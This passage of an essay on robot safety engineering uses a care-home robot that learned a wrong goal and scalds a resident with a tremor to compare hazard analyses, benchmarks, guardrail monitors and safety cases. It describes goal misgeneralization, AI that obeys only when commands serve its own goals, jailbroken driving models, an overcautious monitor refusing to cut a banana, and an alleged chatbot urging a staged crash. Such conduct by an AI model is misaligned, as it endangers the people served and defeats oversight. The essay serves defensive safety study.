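| Not provided | The VLA does not release the cup when the resident has a firm grip and is pulling it towards her | Scalding liquid outside its container |
| Provided | The VLA releases a full cup of tea at 90 °C when the resident's hands are shaking | Scalding cup in the hands of someone who cannot hold it |
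| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The VLA releases the cup before the resident's fingers have closed | Scalding liquid outside its container |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The VLA keeps pouring after the cup is full | Scalding liquid outside its container |

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration, so the example is about pouring. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but that claim doesn't cover the contexts, so an analyst who never thinks of shaking hands will fill in the second row with something else.

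The context must describe the actual state of the world, whatever the controller believes. An analyst writes "when the resident's hands are shaking" and leaves out whether the robot noticed. This also keeps the robot's goal out of the table. Releasing the cup then is unsafe whether the robot misread the nurse, learned the wrong thing or had bad data, so an analyst can identify the unsafe action without assuming anything about the robot's goal.

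### Where the wrong goal goes

Analysts consider causes in the final step, when they write *loss scenarios* to explain how each unsafe control action could occur. In STPA, every controller has a *control algorithm*, which selects its commands, and a *process model*, which represents whatever it controls. A controller may act unsafely because it breaks, because its control algorithm is inadequate, because its process model does not match reality, or because another controller sends it an unsafe command. All six causes of the scald from the background section fit this scheme.

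| Why the VLA released the cup | Where it goes in STPA | A constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The planner took "something hot for her hands" to mean tea | Planner's process model, which then leads to an unsafe command to the VLA | The planner must check an ambiguous request before fetching anything hot |
| Nobody specified what to do about tremors | Planner's control algorithm, flawed as specified | The handover rules must cover residents who cannot hold a full cup |
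| The developers rewarded a quickly closed hand | VLA's control algorithm, shaped by a bad objective | The training score must count what happens after the release |
| The VLA learned from staff with steady hands | VLA's control algorithm, in spite of a good objective | Training and tests must include shaking hands |
| The dispenser reported 50 °C | Planner's process model, from incorrect feedback | A second sensor must measure the drink in the cup |
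| Somebody told the robot to scald her | Unsafe command from a human controller | The robot must not release the cup in this context on anyone's orders |

A wrong goal usually belongs in the control algorithm, where it differs from the controller's responsibilities. Leveson and Thomas describe control as making purposeful decisions to achieve goals, so every controller in STPA has at least one goal. They also have engineers assign responsibilities to each controller. The VLA's responsibility is to get a drink safely to the resident, but its control algorithm gets a cup into her hands fast.

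The scenario for goal misgeneralization might read: "The tea is at 90 °C and the resident's hands are shaking. The VLA releases the cup because its control algorithm, trained on people with steady hands, selects release whenever a person's fingers close. The resident spills the tea on herself." Nothing in the robot has broken, and the scenario is an ordinary STPA entry.

Engineers can choose how to enforce the constraints. To stop the robot releasing a scalding drink to someone who can't hold it, they could fit lids, lower the dispenser's temperature, retrain the VLA, or put a sensor in the gripper that blocks the release. The cooler dispenser and the sensor would work whatever the robot's goal was, so defenders of certified limits should welcome them. STPA can identify the hazards that their approach assumes engineers have already foreseen.

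STPA considers the worst case, and Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave aside how likely that case is. STPA therefore does not supply a failure rate, and an engineer who wants an integrity level for the gripper's sensor has to estimate the risk some other way.

They also claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. This claim needs independent support, because Leveson developed the method and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of citing individual studies. The missile accident and others like it are better evidence, at least for the modest point that failure-based methods miss some causes of accidents.

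### Harm without a fault in the car industry

A driver-assistance camera with no faults can still fail to recognize an overturned truck. ISO 21448 covers such cases in road vehicles under the name *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), and leaves faults to other standards. It distinguishes two kinds of weakness. An *insufficiency of specification* is an incomplete or wrong description of what the system should do in some situation. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit in the system's technical capability, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either can go unnoticed until a *triggering condition* causes it to produce hazardous behavior.

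If nobody wrote a rule about hand tremors, the tea robot has an insufficiency of specification. If there is a rule but the cameras can't detect a tremor, it has a performance insufficiency. The tremor is the triggering condition in both cases.

Goal misgeneralization is harder to classify. The specification may be complete, and the robot may be able to see the tremor and keep hold of the cup, but it learned to do something else. An analyst can still call this a performance insufficiency, since the robot does not meet the specification. However, that label suggests a lack of ability. If engineers respond by fitting better cameras, the robot will see the tremor more clearly and still let go of the cup.

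SOTIF also sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are safe and whether anyone knows about them:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: cold juice for a resident with steady hands | Area 2: tea at 90 °C for a resident with a tremor, once somebody has recognized the danger |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a lukewarm drink for a resident in woolen gloves, which nobody has tried but which would go well | Area 3: tea at 90 °C for a resident with a tremor, before anybody has thought of it |

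Engineers reduce area 2 by changing the design or restricting the system's use. They reduce area 3 by searching for dangerous scenarios, largely through varied testing, until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The scalding tea starts in area 3 and moves to area 2 when a good analysis or an accident reveals the hazard. Once the robot serves cooler tea with a lid, handing a drink to this resident belongs in area 1.

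These areas are harder to keep up to date for a robot that learns, because they describe one version of the system. If the developers retrain the VLA to pour faster, a handover that was safe last month may become unsafe without anyone noticing. It then belongs in area 3, though the old test report still lists it as known and safe.

### Looking beyond the robot's mission

In 2011, Dogramadzi and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory tried a conventional hazard analysis on a design for a robot waiter that fetches drinks. Over six sessions, they worked through part of the robot's task list using guidewords such as "omission", "early" and "late". The guidewords worked well for finding internal errors, such as an arm that knocks over other drinks at the bar, but were little help in identifying what the robot might encounter. A robot that crosses a room too fast might hit a chair or a child,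 and the analysts could not judge how serious the error was without knowing which.

The waiter study also shows how an assumption can hide a hazard. To keep the design simple, the team assumed that drinks would come in bottles or lidded cups and that hot drinks would need no special handling. These assumptions were reasonable for a design the team did not expect to build. But if a care home later used open cups and kept the rest of the analysis, no guideword would prompt anyone to consider the risk of scalding.

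The team's solution was Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, which separates a robot's mission tasks, such as delivering a drink, from everything else it must cope with. Analysts survey the robot's surroundings under three headings: environmental features, such as floors, doors and lighting; obstacles and simple objects, sorted by shape and by whether they move; and agents, which are people, animals and machines that move with a purpose. For each item, they record how the robot might interact with it, how the interaction could go wrong, and what would make the interaction safer.

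A master's student then tried the survey on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The robot can tell that users are keeping up only if they keep a steady hand on top of it, and her list of agents includes users who cannot. The Bristol work therefore covers both causes of the tea accident, but in different studies, since the waiter robot carries drinks and the guide robot meets people with unsteady hands. An analyst would have to combine the two to find the risk of scalding. The survey would be used to identify the tremor, and conventional analysis would cover the tea because handing it over is part of the waiter's mission.

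The evidence that analysts would make this connection in practice is weak. The student's list came from brainstorming, without a visit to a care home. The first workshop session lasted less than two hours and needed help from the method's inventors. Dogramadzi and colleagues admit that their choice of categories is arbitrary, though they argue that everything in the environment falls into one of them.

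### Crossing what is true with what the robot believes

Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, examine the robot's choices directly. For each decision a robot must make, their Decision Safety Analysis, developed at the University of York, combines the real state of the world, the state the robot believes it is in, and its options. They tested the method on small robots that deliver packages in a university building. A robot approaching a blind corner, for example, could keep its speed, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait.

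The same method works for the moment when the care-home robot reaches the resident with a full cup of very hot tea. The table below shows two of the robot's options.

| Resident has a tremor | Robot believes she has a tremor | Robot hands over the full cup | Robot fetches a cooler drink with a lid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Scald, from a bad decision | Safe |
| Yes | No | Scald, from a false belief | Safe, but by luck |
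| No | Yes | Probably no scald, but the decision was still bad | Safe but unnecessary |
| No | No | Probably no scald | Safe but slow |

Better sensors would not help a robot that knows about the tremor and hands over the full cup anyway, because it has no false belief to correct. The fault is in how it chooses, and a wrong goal is one possible reason. The York analysis of the blind corner has an equivalent entry, in which the robot correctly detects the corner and drives on at full speed. Osborne and colleagues also flag outcomes that are safe only because of an error, which an accident count would miss. One example is a detour that the robot takes because it misunderstands its route.

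The analysis produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the system that runs the building's doors and lift. Osborne and colleagues also did a full hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a long-established method that applies guidewords to every step. It ran to 834 lines and added no requirements for the robots. This is good evidence that the York method saves work, though the same team did both analyses and covered only one robot system in a fairly controllable building.

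It is weaker evidence that the method finds everything, because both analyses drew on the same description of the operating domain. If that description left out residents with tremors, both would miss them. The list of options may also be hard to write for a more capable robot. The delivery robots can change only their speed and direction, so four options were enough. A robot with hands and open-ended instructions could also add cold milk, call the nurse, or put the cup in the resident's lap.

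### Putting the robot under someone else's control

In the STPA of the tea example, the robot's AI models were controllers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) instead places the AI in the process that a human controls, and examines how the human could lose control of it. STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA, treats safety as keeping a system within constraints.

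In their framework, a wrong goal can appear as a mistake in the human's process model. The human believes the AI pursues X, but training rewarded something slightly different, or it rewarded X and the AI learned to pursue Y. Tests before deployment did not reveal the difference. A wrong goal can also appear in the controlled process itself, as an AI that complies with commands only when they serve its own goals or do not interfere with them.

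In the care home, this shifts attention to what the nurse thinks the robot is doing. She believes it is trying to give the resident a drink she can manage, but it is trying to get a cup into the resident's hands. In tests with steady-handed staff, the robot would behave the same way under either goal. This suggests a constraint that an analyst looking only at the VLA might not write: before the robot goes into service, its developers must test it in situations where the intended goal and the most likely wrong goals would lead to different behavior. Choosing those situations still requires someone to guess what the most likely wrong goals are.

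Barrett and colleagues show that analysts can enter a wrong goal in an STPA, but not that doing so prevents accidents. They analyze one simple arrangement of human and AI, and their worked example is a hypothetical system that searches chat messages for bomb threats. They do not try to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals in the first place. They make no comparison with other methods and say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee to find every hazard.

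### A goal that appears in no design diagram

Hazard analysts work mainly from documents, and no document states a learned goal. Engineers can draw a box labeled "VLA", but the control algorithm inside it consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote or can read. A critic could fairly say that an analyst who enters "wrong goal" for that box has named the problem without analyzing it.

Defenders can reply that nobody has a diagram of a pilot's mind either. STPA has always included people as controllers. A person's control algorithm is how they make decisions, shaped by training, procedures and experience, and their process model is their mental model of the situation. Leveson and Thomas note that control structures often contain components, such as people, that nobody can simulate. They also don't assume that people will obey instructions, since a pilot may disregard air traffic control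 when safety requires it. Barrett and colleagues add that humans and AI systems are both "grown", both depend on large neural networks that are hard to inspect, and both may deceive.

This reply works well for finding unsafe actions. In the tea example, the analyst needed to know only that the robot could let go of the cup and that some residents' hands shake, not what was inside the box labeled "VLA".

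STPA works less well for finding causes, because it covers controllers with false beliefs much more fully than controllers with the wrong aims. In their guidance on human controllers, Leveson and Thomas list four mental models that may be wrong, covering the environment, the automation, the controlled process and other controllers. All four are beliefs about the world. They also list human problems such as distraction, overreliance on automation and confusion about what mode a machine is in, which mostly affect people who want the right outcome but make a mistake. They do consider adversaries, but as people who tamper with signals or software.

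Analysts also know much about people that is not in any diagram. They can ask a nurse why she did something and safely assume that she does not want to scald anyone. Even without a rule about tremors, she would probably keep hold of the cup. Osborne and colleagues similarly observe that traditional systems rely on human operators to handle situations that nobody anticipated. Barrett and colleagues concede that AI may differ from people in kind in its speed, its optimization pressure and how far its deception can scale. A badly trained VLA may also work in hundreds of care homes, while a careless nurse works in one.

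Analysts can still write constraints, but the objection affects how much they can trust them. Lids, cooler water and a gripper that will not release a scalding cup protect the resident regardless of what the VLA has learned. The constraint "Train it with shaking hands" depends on a guess about what the VLA learned and why. If the guess is wrong, the retrained robot may wait for a firm grip from people who resemble those in the new training data, but still let go too early for a resident with weak hands that don't shake.

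## The case for robots and monitors that judge whether an action is safe in context

A rule about weak hands would still not cover a resident who is falling asleep, or one who is already holding a telephone in her good hand. A nurse doesn't need a list of such rules, because she knows hot tea can burn and can see whether someone is ready to take it. A third group of researchers wants to build that judgment into the robot.

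Sinha and colleagues study *semantic safety*, meaning safety that depends on what objects and actions mean in context, as well as on geometry and force. In their household examples, a robot shouldn't leave a blanket on a space heater, serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, or hand a whole blueberry to a one-year-old. They consider it infeasible to list every constraint of this kind, and the number of possible combinations supports their view. A home with 300 kinds of object has 44,850 possible pairs, such as blanket and heater. Most pairs are harmless, and the others may be dangerous only at certain times, such as when the heater is on.

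Physical safety is formally defined as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states. To treat semantic safety the same way, engineers would need a state that includes facts like "allergic to peanuts", and Sinha and colleagues think such a state would be extremely hard to define. They add that semantic mistakes often take longer to cause harm. A filter that looks only as far ahead as the robot's stopping time would not flag a blanket on a heater that is set to turn on later.

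They sort the risks of general-purpose robots into three groups. *Contextual hazards* depend on the situation, and include ordinary collisions and the blanket example. *Misalignment* is behavior that violates people's values even though the user meant no harm. A robot told to pick up a bag of chips might crush them, or one told to clean might sweep the trash under the rug. *Adversarial actors* misuse the robot or attack it, for instance by editing a warning sign out of its camera images.

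The scald could belong in any of these groups. The robot may not have detected that the resident couldn't hold the cup, it may have detected the tremor and let go anyway, or a visitor may have tampered with the care record. A system that could see her hands, recognize the danger and keep the gripper closed would prevent the scald in all three cases. Researchers disagree about where to put such a system. Some would build the judgment into the model that runs the robot, while others prefer separate monitors that can overrule it.

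### Rules in plain language

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into a robot because nobody knew how to program English. Language models have removed that obstacle. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) steer models with *constitutions*, lists of rules in ordinary language placed at the start of the prompt.

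The Google DeepMind team used a model to generate most of the rules by describing accidents that could happen in pictured homes and offices. One rule is "I should pass objects to humans safely and respectfully." It doesn't mention tea or tremors, but a model that can predict what scalding liquid does could apply it to shaking hands, weak hands and the woman with the telephone. The rule can be short because the model interprets "safely" in each situation, but it is of little use if the model interprets it badly.

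Sermanet and colleagues looked for gaps in rules by having a model invent a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amend the rule to cover it, and repeat. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids injuring a human being, so a robot that obeyed it literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimize harm instead.

### How the ASIMOV benchmark scores judgment

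Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to test how well models recognize undesirable actions. For the picture questions, they began with photographs of harmless scenes. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, suggested a risky change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edited the picture accordingly. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the dinner table. For the text questions, a model turned American emergency-room records from 2023 into short scenarios, such as a man slicing carrots who forgets to use the slicer's guard.

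An item about the tea might read: "You are a care-home robot. The resident's hands are shaking. Instruction: hand her a full cup of tea at 90 °C. Is the instruction undesirable?" If there is a constitution, the question is instead whether the instruction violates it. The score is the percentage of answers that match human judgments. In an adversary mode, the prompt also tells the model to treat good as bad but still strictly obey any constitution.

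| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Length in characters | Score, normal mode | Score, adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about being a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The team's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal use, the model scored only about four percentage points higher with a constitution as long as a short novel than with none, and slightly lower than with two lines about being a good person. Part of the four-point gain may come from wording, since the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question.

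The long constitution helped far more in adversary mode, but that mode included an instruction to keep obeying the rules, which a real attacker would be unlikely to give. Amendments did not always help, and ten rounds of them lowered the average score of Asimov's Three Laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, adding videos and tests of whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. For each text scenario, a model must name the most likely injury, rate its severity, say how a proposed action would change the risk, and rate the severity again after the action.

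| Test in ASIMOV-2.0 | Items | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury, from text | 319 | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Say how an action changes the risk, from text | 319 | 74% correct for the best model |
| Rate the severity after the action, from text | 319 | 66% correct for the best model |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury, from video | 287 | Gemini 2.5 Pro within half a second in 56% of videos |
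| Point only at objects the robot may handle, from images | 164 | Violations in 38.6% of cases for the best model and 75% for the worst |

The models were better at recognizing a danger than at judging how an action would affect it, and avoiding the tea robot's mistake requires judging an action. They also recognized risks less reliably in video than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Small, fast models, the kind most likely to fit on board a robot, generally did worse than large ones.

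Training can improve these results. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini model for robots on just 200 images with constraints. The model learned to list the objects in view and mark each as allowed or forbidden before answering. Its violation rate was then lower than that of any of the major models. Its pointing also remained about as accurate as before, which matters because a model that never pointed at anything would have a perfect violation rate.

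Google reports that its latest planning model for robots outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models on two safety benchmarks, one for following physical constraints and one for detecting people nearby (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). The model also halted a humanoid when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. This is useful in addition to a certified protective stop, but using it as a replacement would make stopping depend on the model again.

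The same model finds key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 s. If a dispenser pours 40 ml a second, stopping 0.96 s late adds about 38 ml to the cup.

Google released a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with the model in July 2026. According to Parada, it measures whether a planner refuses unsafe calls involving the vision-language-action model (VLA), predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Robots have to make these decisions while working, so the benchmark should be more informative than one that only tests labeling. But Google built both the benchmark and the model, so independent results would be more convincing.

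### What a question leaves out

The imaginary tea item contains the words "shaking" and "90 °C", so whoever wrote it has already noticed the two facts that matter and asked the right question about them. In the care home, the robot has to notice a tremor without being asked, while also steering an arm. Sermanet and colleagues found that models could often answer their generated picture questions without looking at the picture, so they wrote a separate set by hand in which the answer depends on the image.

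The model that answers questions about safety may not be the one that controls the robot, so a planner could correctly classify the handover as undesirable while the VLA still releases the cup. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that its on-device VLA has limited ability to generalize to unfamiliar tasks, and quizzing the planner would not reveal that limit.

Tests that only collect answers also don't show what happens after the robot responds. Feng and colleagues note that real robots work in a continuous loop, where a single action can immediately change the risk. A robot that refuses to hand over the tea is still holding scalding liquid beside a woman who is reaching for it. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticizes earlier evaluations for focusing on narrow judgments such as accept or refuse, and also assesses whether a robot should recover by itself or let a human take over. Benchmarks such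 as HazardArena test the robot's behavior directly.

The scenarios may also be easier than real life, because Jindal and colleagues removed those on which their human raters disagreed. This makes the scoring fairer but excludes some of the cases in which a robot would most need good judgment.

Finally, these tests are too small to show the reliability that safety engineers expect. Jindal and colleagues hope that closing the gaps will help AI systems meet IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. But even a perfect score on all 319 text items could not rule out, at 95% confidence, an error rate of about 0.9%. At that rate, a robot that made 100 such judgments a day could get almost one wrong every day. Most errors would injure nobody, but PL a, the weakest performance level in ISO 13849, allows at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours.

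Question-and-answer tests are still useful. Sinha and colleagues note that developers will have to rely heavily on offline tests because testing dangerous situations in the real world is itself dangerous. A bad score is informative even if a good one isn't, since a model that judges it safe to give a full cup of scalding tea to someone with a tremor should not be running the robot.

### Two gates between the model and the motors

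The second version of the view puts judgment outside the model. Joonkyung Kim, Wenxi Chen and colleagues, in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, propose a guardrail made up of a monitoring layer and two gates. Every plan and command must pass through it before reaching the motors.

The *monitoring layer* checks for problems in what the robot perceives, plans and does. It might compare the camera's view with a depth sensor's readings, use a second AI model to review the plan for flaws, and check the arm's distance from people. It sends the results to the gates and takes no action itself.

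The *decision gate* reads the plan. If the risk is too high, it blocks the plan and makes the planner try again or ask the user what they meant. The *action gate* works on motor commands, as do the safety filters that defenders of certified limits favor. It can slow the arm, change its path or stop it, even if the plan looked sensible.

Kim and colleagues want the guardrail to share no parameters or training objectives with the models it checks, so that engineers can verify and update it separately. Their paper illustrates its argument with scenarios but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often the gates would catch a bad plan.

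### Turning a meaning into a distance

A safety filter can enforce only what it can calculate. Kim and colleagues cite *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* by Brunke and colleagues (2025) for the point that a physical filter can't infer when the context makes handing over a knife dangerous. Something else has to recognize the danger and express it in quantities the filter uses.

Their example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with the fixed rule "no hot objects near children" would reject the plan and leave the robot frozen, still holding the pan. In the better arrangement, the monitoring layer sets a keep-out zone that moves with the child, with a radius of perhaps 0.3 m for an ordinary object and 1.0 m for a hot one. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can maintain that distance, and the robot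 slows down and puts the pan down farther away.

A control barrier function can use this radius directly. Let h be the distance to the child minus the radius, and let the filter limit the approach speed to h per second. At 1.2 m from the child, a robot carrying an ordinary object has an h of 0.9 m and may approach at up to 0.9 m/s. With a hot pan, h is 0.2 m and the limit is 0.2 m/s. The semantic judgment changes only the radius, so the calculation is the same in both cases. If the monitoring layer misclassifies the hot pan as cold, the filter will work correctly but enforce the wrong distance.

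Keeping the robot at a distance doesn't solve the tea problem, because it can't hand someone a cup from a meter away. For the handover, the monitoring layer would have to send a different constraint, such as "keep the gripper closed while the drink is above a set temperature, unless the person has a firm grip on the cup".

### The tea at each gate

Suppose that the monitoring layer learns about tremors only from the care record, and that the action gate checks only distance, speed and force.

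| Moment | The care record lists the tremor | The care record omits the tremor |
|---|---|---|
| The planner proposes to hand over a full cup at 90 °C | The decision gate rejects the plan, and the planner chooses a cooler drink in a cup with a lid | The decision gate approves the plan |
| The robot carries the cup past another resident | The action gate applies the ordinary clearance | The action gate applies the larger clearance for hot objects and slows the robot down |
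| The VLA signals the gripper to open | The resident receives a drink she can manage | The movement is slow and gentle, so the action gate permits it, and she spills the tea in her lap |

In the right-hand column, both gates work as designed and the resident still gets burned. A camera on her hands and a constraint on the gripper could prevent this, but only if someone included them. By default, the gripper should stay closed whenever the monitor's confidence is low, so the robot also needs somewhere safe to put the cup.

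A robot with one VLA and no planner is harder to protect because it has no written plan to screen. Kim and colleagues therefore bypass the decision gate and rely mainly on the action gate. They acknowledge that this offers only limited protection against inappropriate decisions. The protection is thus weakest when the goal is hidden in the VLA's parameters, where goal misgeneralization would put it.

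### What each version says against the other

Kim and colleagues object to relying on judgment inside the model mainly because nothing can stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. Training can make a model behave better in typical cases, but it doesn't set limits that the model cannot break. If the model meets a situation unlike its training data, or someone gets it to ignore its rules, its judgment and its commands both go wrong at once.

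An experiment by Sermanet and colleagues supports separate checking. They took seven driving situations in which other researchers had tricked a model into giving dangerous commands, and had a second model review the commands. With no constitution, the reviewer judged five of the seven situations correctly. It got all seven right after they told it to reason first and reminded it that the situation was real. Seven is a tiny sample, and the result applies only if the attacker hasn't also tricked the reviewer.

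Defenders of judgment inside the model can reply that a monitor must be able to recognize what is unsafe. Kim and colleagues themselves criticize plan monitors for often relying on someone to supply complete and correct safety requirements, which brings back the problem of the endless list. Sinha and colleagues say monitors may have to be "safety generalists", with an understanding as broad as the robot's. Such a monitor would probably be another large AI model, which can also misjudge, may be too slow, and may make the same mistakes as the planner.

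The two versions are compatible. Sermanet and colleagues sketch an independent "safety brain" that would use a constitution to check the main model's commands, though they haven't built it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends connecting the VLA to both a reasoning model for semantic safety and low-level safety controllers. Neither arrangement helps if the robot's information is false. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot told to deliver a cake that is really a bomb, a deception that no constitution can reveal without trustworthy sensor data.

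A monitor can also be too cautious. In a live demonstration, a model that checked instructions against a constitution rejected an instruction to cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. A monitor that was as strict about hot drinks would prevent scalds, but only by stopping the robot from serving residents any tea.

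## The case for a safety case that argues about the robot's goals

Monitors and filters check single actions once the robot is at work, but the care home's managers must first decide whether to let it in. A fourth group thinks the managers should see an argument about the robot's goals before they decide. On this view, a robot that chooses its own steps towards an outcome is an agent, and a certificate for its brakes doesn't show whether that outcome is good. Its developers should therefore argue, with evidence, that it pursues what people want it to pursue.

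### Why a robot that passes its tests may be the worrying one

In *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit launched in 2026, worries about robots that do very well in evaluations and then cause harm nobody expected. The tea robot fits this description. The Institute is less concerned with ordinary clumsiness. Robot foundation models typically succeed at 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled benchmarks, and developers must fix the remaining failures because nobody will buy a home robot that fails so often.

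Buyers would also reject a robot known for scalding people, so the market offers some protection here. But they would find out only after a robot had scalded someone. If the harm is rare or slow to appear, a company could sell thousands of robots before buyers learned of it.

There is little evidence for the more alarming kinds of wrong goal. The Institute describes a lawsuit over claims that Google's Gemini gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. The Institute argues that a model with a body could have acted without him. But it concedes in a footnote that the goal arose in a long conversation with a person, and that it knows of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals unprompted. It expects home robots to have long interactions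 with people too, which is plausible but isn't evidence of such goals. The Institute also raises money for research on this problem.

The admission weakens the case for arguing about goals only a little, because the tea robot learned its wrong goal from steady-handed staff, without malice or a long conversation.

### How a safety case fits together

A safety case has three basic parts: a *claim* about the system, *evidence* that bears on the claim, and an *argument* that explains why the evidence supports it. Suppose the tea robot has completed 500 handovers to staff without a spill. This evidence supports a claim about residents only if staff hands are a fair substitute for residents' hands, and having to write that argument down makes its weakness hard to miss.

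*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It objects that some recent safety cases for advanced AI leave out the argument. In one example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack is supported by evidence but no argument.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) describe the notation's six elements in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*.

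| Element | What it contains | In the tea robot's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim about the system | "The robot is acceptably safe to serve drinks in this care home" |
| Strategy | The reasoning that splits a claim into smaller ones | Argue separately about abilities, hazards, aims and detection |
| Context | The conditions under which to read the claim | Drinks only, ground floor, daytime, one version of the model |
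| Assumption | Something the developers take as true | Staff keep the care records up to date |
| Justification | Why a claim or step is acceptable | Why a mannequin's shaking hands can represent a resident's |
| Solution | The evidence | Results of the handover tests |

"Goal" in this notation means a claim about the system, and has nothing to do with what the robot is trying to achieve.

Yan and colleagues reproduce a standard example in which the safety of a control system depends on the assumption "All hazards have been identified". For a robot that takes open-ended instructions, identifying all the hazards is the hardest part of the job, so the safety case should treat this assumption as a claim and support it with evidence.

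Some safety cases also list *defeaters*, which record what could undo a claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes them in a safety case for "RobotCorp" that was written to try out a method. Listing defeaters is useful because developers have to say in advance what would change their minds.

### Four claims about the tea robot

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no safety case for a general-purpose robot, though companies may have written some and kept them private. Despite its name, the RobotCorp case concerns a coding agent. It argues only that developers could make a case for deploying the agent safely after they build the planned controls and collect the evidence.

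A safety case for the tea robot would be at a similarly early stage. It might have four main claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Inability:** the robot cannot do serious harm | Certified limits on speed and force, and tests showing that the dispenser cannot heat water enough to scald | The robot can reach a kettle |
| **Hazards:** the developers have found the ways it could hurt someone | An STPA, visits to the care home, and records of near misses | A near miss that matches nothing on the list of hazards |
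| **Goals:** within the operating domain, the robot pursues what its developers intended | Training records, and tests in which right and wrong goals lead to different actions | The robot detects a shaking hand and still lets go of a full, hot cup |
| **Detection:** monitors and staff catch departures in time | Trials with deliberately planted mistakes, and measured reaction times | A planted mistake gets through, or the stop comes after the gripper has opened |

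If the inability claim holds for a hazard, the robot's goals don't matter for that hazard. Where the robot can do harm, the developers need both the goal claim and the detection claim, because neither is likely to be certain. All three claims depend on the hazard claim, because developers won't test for a danger they haven't thought of.

### The robot cannot do serious harm

The UK's AI Security Institute has reasoned that capability tests are enough when a model is unable to cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Like a certified limit, this argument holds whatever the model's goals are.

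But researchers who write safety cases for advanced AI often have enormous harms in mind. Feakins and colleagues cite one definition of catastrophe that requires billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The tea robot could scald a resident every week without causing a catastrophe by that definition. By a care home's standards, the robot is unable to do serious harm only if engineers have added safeguards such as lids, speed limits and a dispenser set to a lower temperature.

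Some of the evidence can be mathematical. Yan and colleagues translate requirements written in a restricted form of English into statements that software can check against a model of the robot's control program. The results go into the safety case automatically, which keeps the evidence current when the program changes. Their case studies include a robot that delivers mail and one that removes screws. The method needs a description of the program's possible states and the rules for moving between them. Engineers could write such a description for the dispenser, but not for a vision-language-action model (VLA).

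### The developers have found the hazards

The University of York publishes guidance on safety cases for autonomous systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues reissued in July 2026. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage method that derives safety requirements by analyzing a system in its environment. For the tea robot, SACE would add a traceable link between the care home's residents and what the robot must be able to do. If some residents have tremors, the safety case should contain a requirement about tremors and evidence that the robot meets it.

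According to the same paper, SACE is for domains that are complex but *known*. A care home may be well known when the analysts visit but change later, for example when a new resident arrives with a guide dog.

Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case when development begins and update it until they retire the system. They compare AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Tests before release are only one part of the argument. A team that did this for the tea robot might notice the missing tremors while collecting training data, when they are still easy to add.

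They also describe goal misspecification, in which developers give a system the wrong objective, as a well-established hazard. They then ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only when it threatens billions of dollars in damage, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming. In a care home, it should count as one as soon as it could injure a single resident.

### The robot's goals match the intended ones

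The main evidence for the goal claim would be tests that distinguish the intended goal from likely wrong ones. An STPA can already call for such tests. For example, the developers might worry that the robot's goal is to get a cup into someone's hands as fast as possible, or to make a sensor in the cup report a closed hand.

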